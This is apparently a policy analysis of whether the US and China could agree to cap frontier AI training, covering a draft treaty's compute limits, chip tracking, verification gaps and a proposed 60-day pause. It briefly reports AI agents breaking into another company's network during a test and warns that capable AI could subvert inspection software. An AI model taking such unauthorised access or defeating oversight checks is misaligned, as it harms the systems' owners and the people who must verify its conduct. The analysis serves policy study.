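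In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Yoshua Bengio and other foreign colleagues in proposing "red lines" for AI. They met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of conferences for senior researchers. One red line was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. If the governments ever negotiate, their advisers will already agree on some of what to forbid. But the scientists who sign such statements do not set policy, and neither does Gao Wen, who told the Hong Kong forum that China should reject restrictions.

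### Why Beijing might refuse

China wants AI in use throughout its economy. The AI+ Initiative, published in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could pursue these targets under a limit, because factories can install models that already exist. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals could give up the largest training runs more easily than one that wants to reach superintelligence first.

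Self-reliance is a bigger obstacle. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should master advanced chips and basic software for itself, though in the same speech he warned that AI brings unprecedented risks. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. A country that has paid for its own chip industry will not want to be told it can't use the chips to train its next model, and it will not want foreigners to count them either.

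Export controls make it harder to discuss a limit with China. The US Commerce Department moved on 16 November to restrict the renting of chips to Chinese companies, and the rule took effect three days later, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips remained unresolved at the meeting. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides would find it easier to make progress on farm trade. If the US proposed a limit while restricting China's access to chips, officials in Beijing could see the limit as another way of holding China down.

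A joint limit would also freeze China some months behind the United States, which gives it a reason to refuse. But China might still prefer a limit if it expects to fall further behind without one. It has perhaps a sixth to a tenth of America's compute, and AI is starting to do AI research, which could widen the gap. Tighter export controls would strengthen China's motive to accept a limit, but would also make its leaders less likely to trust an American offer.

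### What the talks have produced

The American and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and agreed to resume them at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials favoured the talks because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend even if neither intends to limit AI.

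China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington summit then ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

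If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke into an American hospital network during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could use the channel to explain the accident before Washington mistook it for an attack. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

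The clearest refusal since the summit has come from the American side. Trump said on 26 September that a leading country does not "open it up". Three days later a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking through the new dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

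Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But when he met Xi there the same day, by the Chinese account, he called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI.

Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release at the November talks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither that report nor Xiong's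 account of the meeting mentions any result on testing, and Xiong's doesn't mention the military agreement either.

The agreement goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it applies to how armies use AI, not to how companies develop it. The strike on the school in Minab would have complied with the agreement because an officer approved it, and a small drone strike may not count as "major".

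Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult. The record so far supports her view, as China will talk and will accept measures that demand little of it. Nobody knows whether it would accept a limit on training, because no one in power has proposed one to it. Amodei may be right that the chance of China joining a global pause is "very low", but his estimate is a guess, since no American president has offered it one.

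### What a treaty would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of such an offer. It was written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and contains the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

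The treaty limits the number of calculations that go into training a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

It also bans using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

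These limits are so low that the treaty would have forbidden DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because 10^24 operations will produce a better model next year than they do today.

A milder treaty with a higher limit could use the same inspectors and would be easier to enforce. The table below assumes that a violator trains for 100 days on Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, and that each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

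| Size of training run | H100 chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 30,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,000 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 300 | 0.45 megawatts |

A site that draws 45 megawatts needs its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A site that draws 0.45 megawatts uses about as much electricity as a few hundred American homes and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. But by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so a limit of 10^26, the easiest of the three to check, would have allowed them. A limit low enough to restrict such models would be much harder to enforce.

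### Finding the chips

Because small data centres are easy to hide, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the production line and follow them to their buyers.

Older chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for them using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, informers and surprise inspections. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site.

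Many chip owners in China have already hidden their chips once. Nanos and colleagues estimate that smuggled chips equivalent to roughly a million H100s have reached the country despite American export controls. A banned training run of 10^24 operations would need 300 H100s, or 0.03 per cent of that total. If inspectors found 99.9 per cent of the smuggled chips, the rest would still be enough for three such runs.

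A Chinese company that honestly declared its smuggled chips would also incriminate itself and give American prosecutors the names of its suppliers. Washington would probably have to promise an amnesty first, and members of Congress who have spent years trying to stop the smuggling would hate it.

China's own chip factories pose a similar problem. When almost every advanced chip was made in Taiwan on machines from a few foreign suppliers, the United States and its allies could count production fairly well without Chinese help. As Huawei makes more chips, counting will depend on access to factories that China built to escape American control. An agreement reached a few years from now would be harder to check, even if relations had improved by then.

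Chinese officials would have just as much reason to suspect the United States, which has several times as many chips to declare. They would want their own inspectors inside American data centres, where the world's most valuable models are stored. Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty.

Under the draft, a council that starts with only the United States and China must approve surprise inspections, and both countries must agree to its decisions. This seems to let either country block a search of its own sites. A refusal would at least be informative, and each country could still use its own satellites and spies.

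### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to work out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, since the same hardware can do both. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must exchange enormous amounts of data to keep their copies of it synchronized, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to serve customers but too little for a large training run.

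To check compliance with a limit, Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, because methods for checking remotely are still at an early stage and an owner might defeat them simply by refusing a software update. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do most of the checking, so that fewer inspectors are needed and companies can use their chips more freely.

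| Method | What it could confirm | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | That a large data centre is there and running | Yes |
| Electricity records | How much power a site draws | Yes, but foreign inspectors would need access |
| Sales and factory records | Where new chips went | Partly, through export licences |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips there are and how they are connected | For nuclear sites; only a proposal for AI |
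| Remote reports from chips | Where a chip is and what software it has | In early development |
| Tamper-resistant devices on chips | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Only a proposal |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether researchers are working on banned methods | For other weapons; only a proposal for AI |

Existing verification methods work well for finding large data centres, but most of the methods for checking what is happening inside them have yet to be developed or agreed.

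### What would escape

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 300 chips to train in 100 days would then take about 100 chips a year later, 33 after two years and 11 after three. The treaty's limit is 16 chips, so by the third year a cheat could train the model without needing to hide from the inspectors.

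A single discovery can also have a sudden effect. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress.

The treaty bans some research as well as large training runs. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for banned methods in the training runs they approve. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on paper, without a large facility.

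Violations would also be easier to detect in the United States than in China, because a Chinese engineer who told a reporter about a secret project might go to prison even if the treaty promised to protect whistleblowers.

AI already does a good deal of AI research, by Amodei's account, which weakens an assumption behind the year-old draft treaty. The draft concentrates on training because its designers hoped to stop before AI could do much of this research. They warned that after that point governments would also have to control how people run models. A cheat could use an existing model at a monitored site to search for better algorithms, and might look to an inspector like any other customer. Anyone can also download a capable open-weight model and train it further. Sixteen unmonitored H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would pass the treaty's limit for such further training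 in about six months.

More capable AI could attack the inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand a highly capable AI. A model that can find flaws in Linux might also find them in the software that reports what a chip is doing.

All these weaknesses grow with time. In the first year or two, the danger would come mainly from the few companies that can already train frontier models, in data centres that intelligence agencies mostly know about. After ten years, it might come from anyone with a rack of chips and a clever idea. Inspectors could therefore check a short agreement much better than the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

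### Testing China with a short pause

The United States could find out more about China's willingness to join a limit by offering a short, conditional pause. Kennedy made a similar conditional offer in June 1963, when he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. American laboratories might stop all training runs above 10^25 operations for 60 days. Washington would announce at the start what China had to do for the pause to continue, and the laboratories would resume on day 61 if China had not done it.

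The condition should be something that outsiders can see. Beijing could publish an order to its laboratories, hand over a list of its large data centres and admit foreign inspectors to one of them. American analysts could compare the list with satellite images and their estimates of how many chips China has. They would know within weeks if several large sites were missing. Asking Chinese laboratories only to stop training would be little use, because their chips would go on serving customers and their power use might hardly change. Starting with disclosure and inspection resembles the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, which begins with openness and adds limits later.

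If Chinese laboratories kept their usual pace, the 60 days would use up about a quarter of an eight-month lead. China could also exploit the offer by listing only the data centres that foreigners already knew about and continuing to train elsewhere, or by meeting the first condition and then arguing for months over the second. American politicians who had staked their reputations on the pause would be tempted to extend it anyway.

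To reduce these risks, each extension could require a new step from China, such as a second inspection or a count of chips. American companies could keep their staff and data centres ready to resume. Washington could keep its export controls in place during the test, so that the pause would not help China buy more chips.

That last precaution would make a Chinese refusal harder to interpret. China's leaders might reject any limit on AI, or they might reject one only while the United States restricts their chips. Washington could find out which by offering to relax a minor control in return for a limit that inspectors could check. Amodei has ruled out such a trade, and after the November rule few in Congress seem likely to support it.

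China could run the same experiment on the United States. It would risk little by offering to stop large training runs for 60 days if the Americans did too, since it could withdraw the offer if Trump refused. The offer would also give Bessent, who says America can't pause because China won't, a specific proposal to accept or reject.
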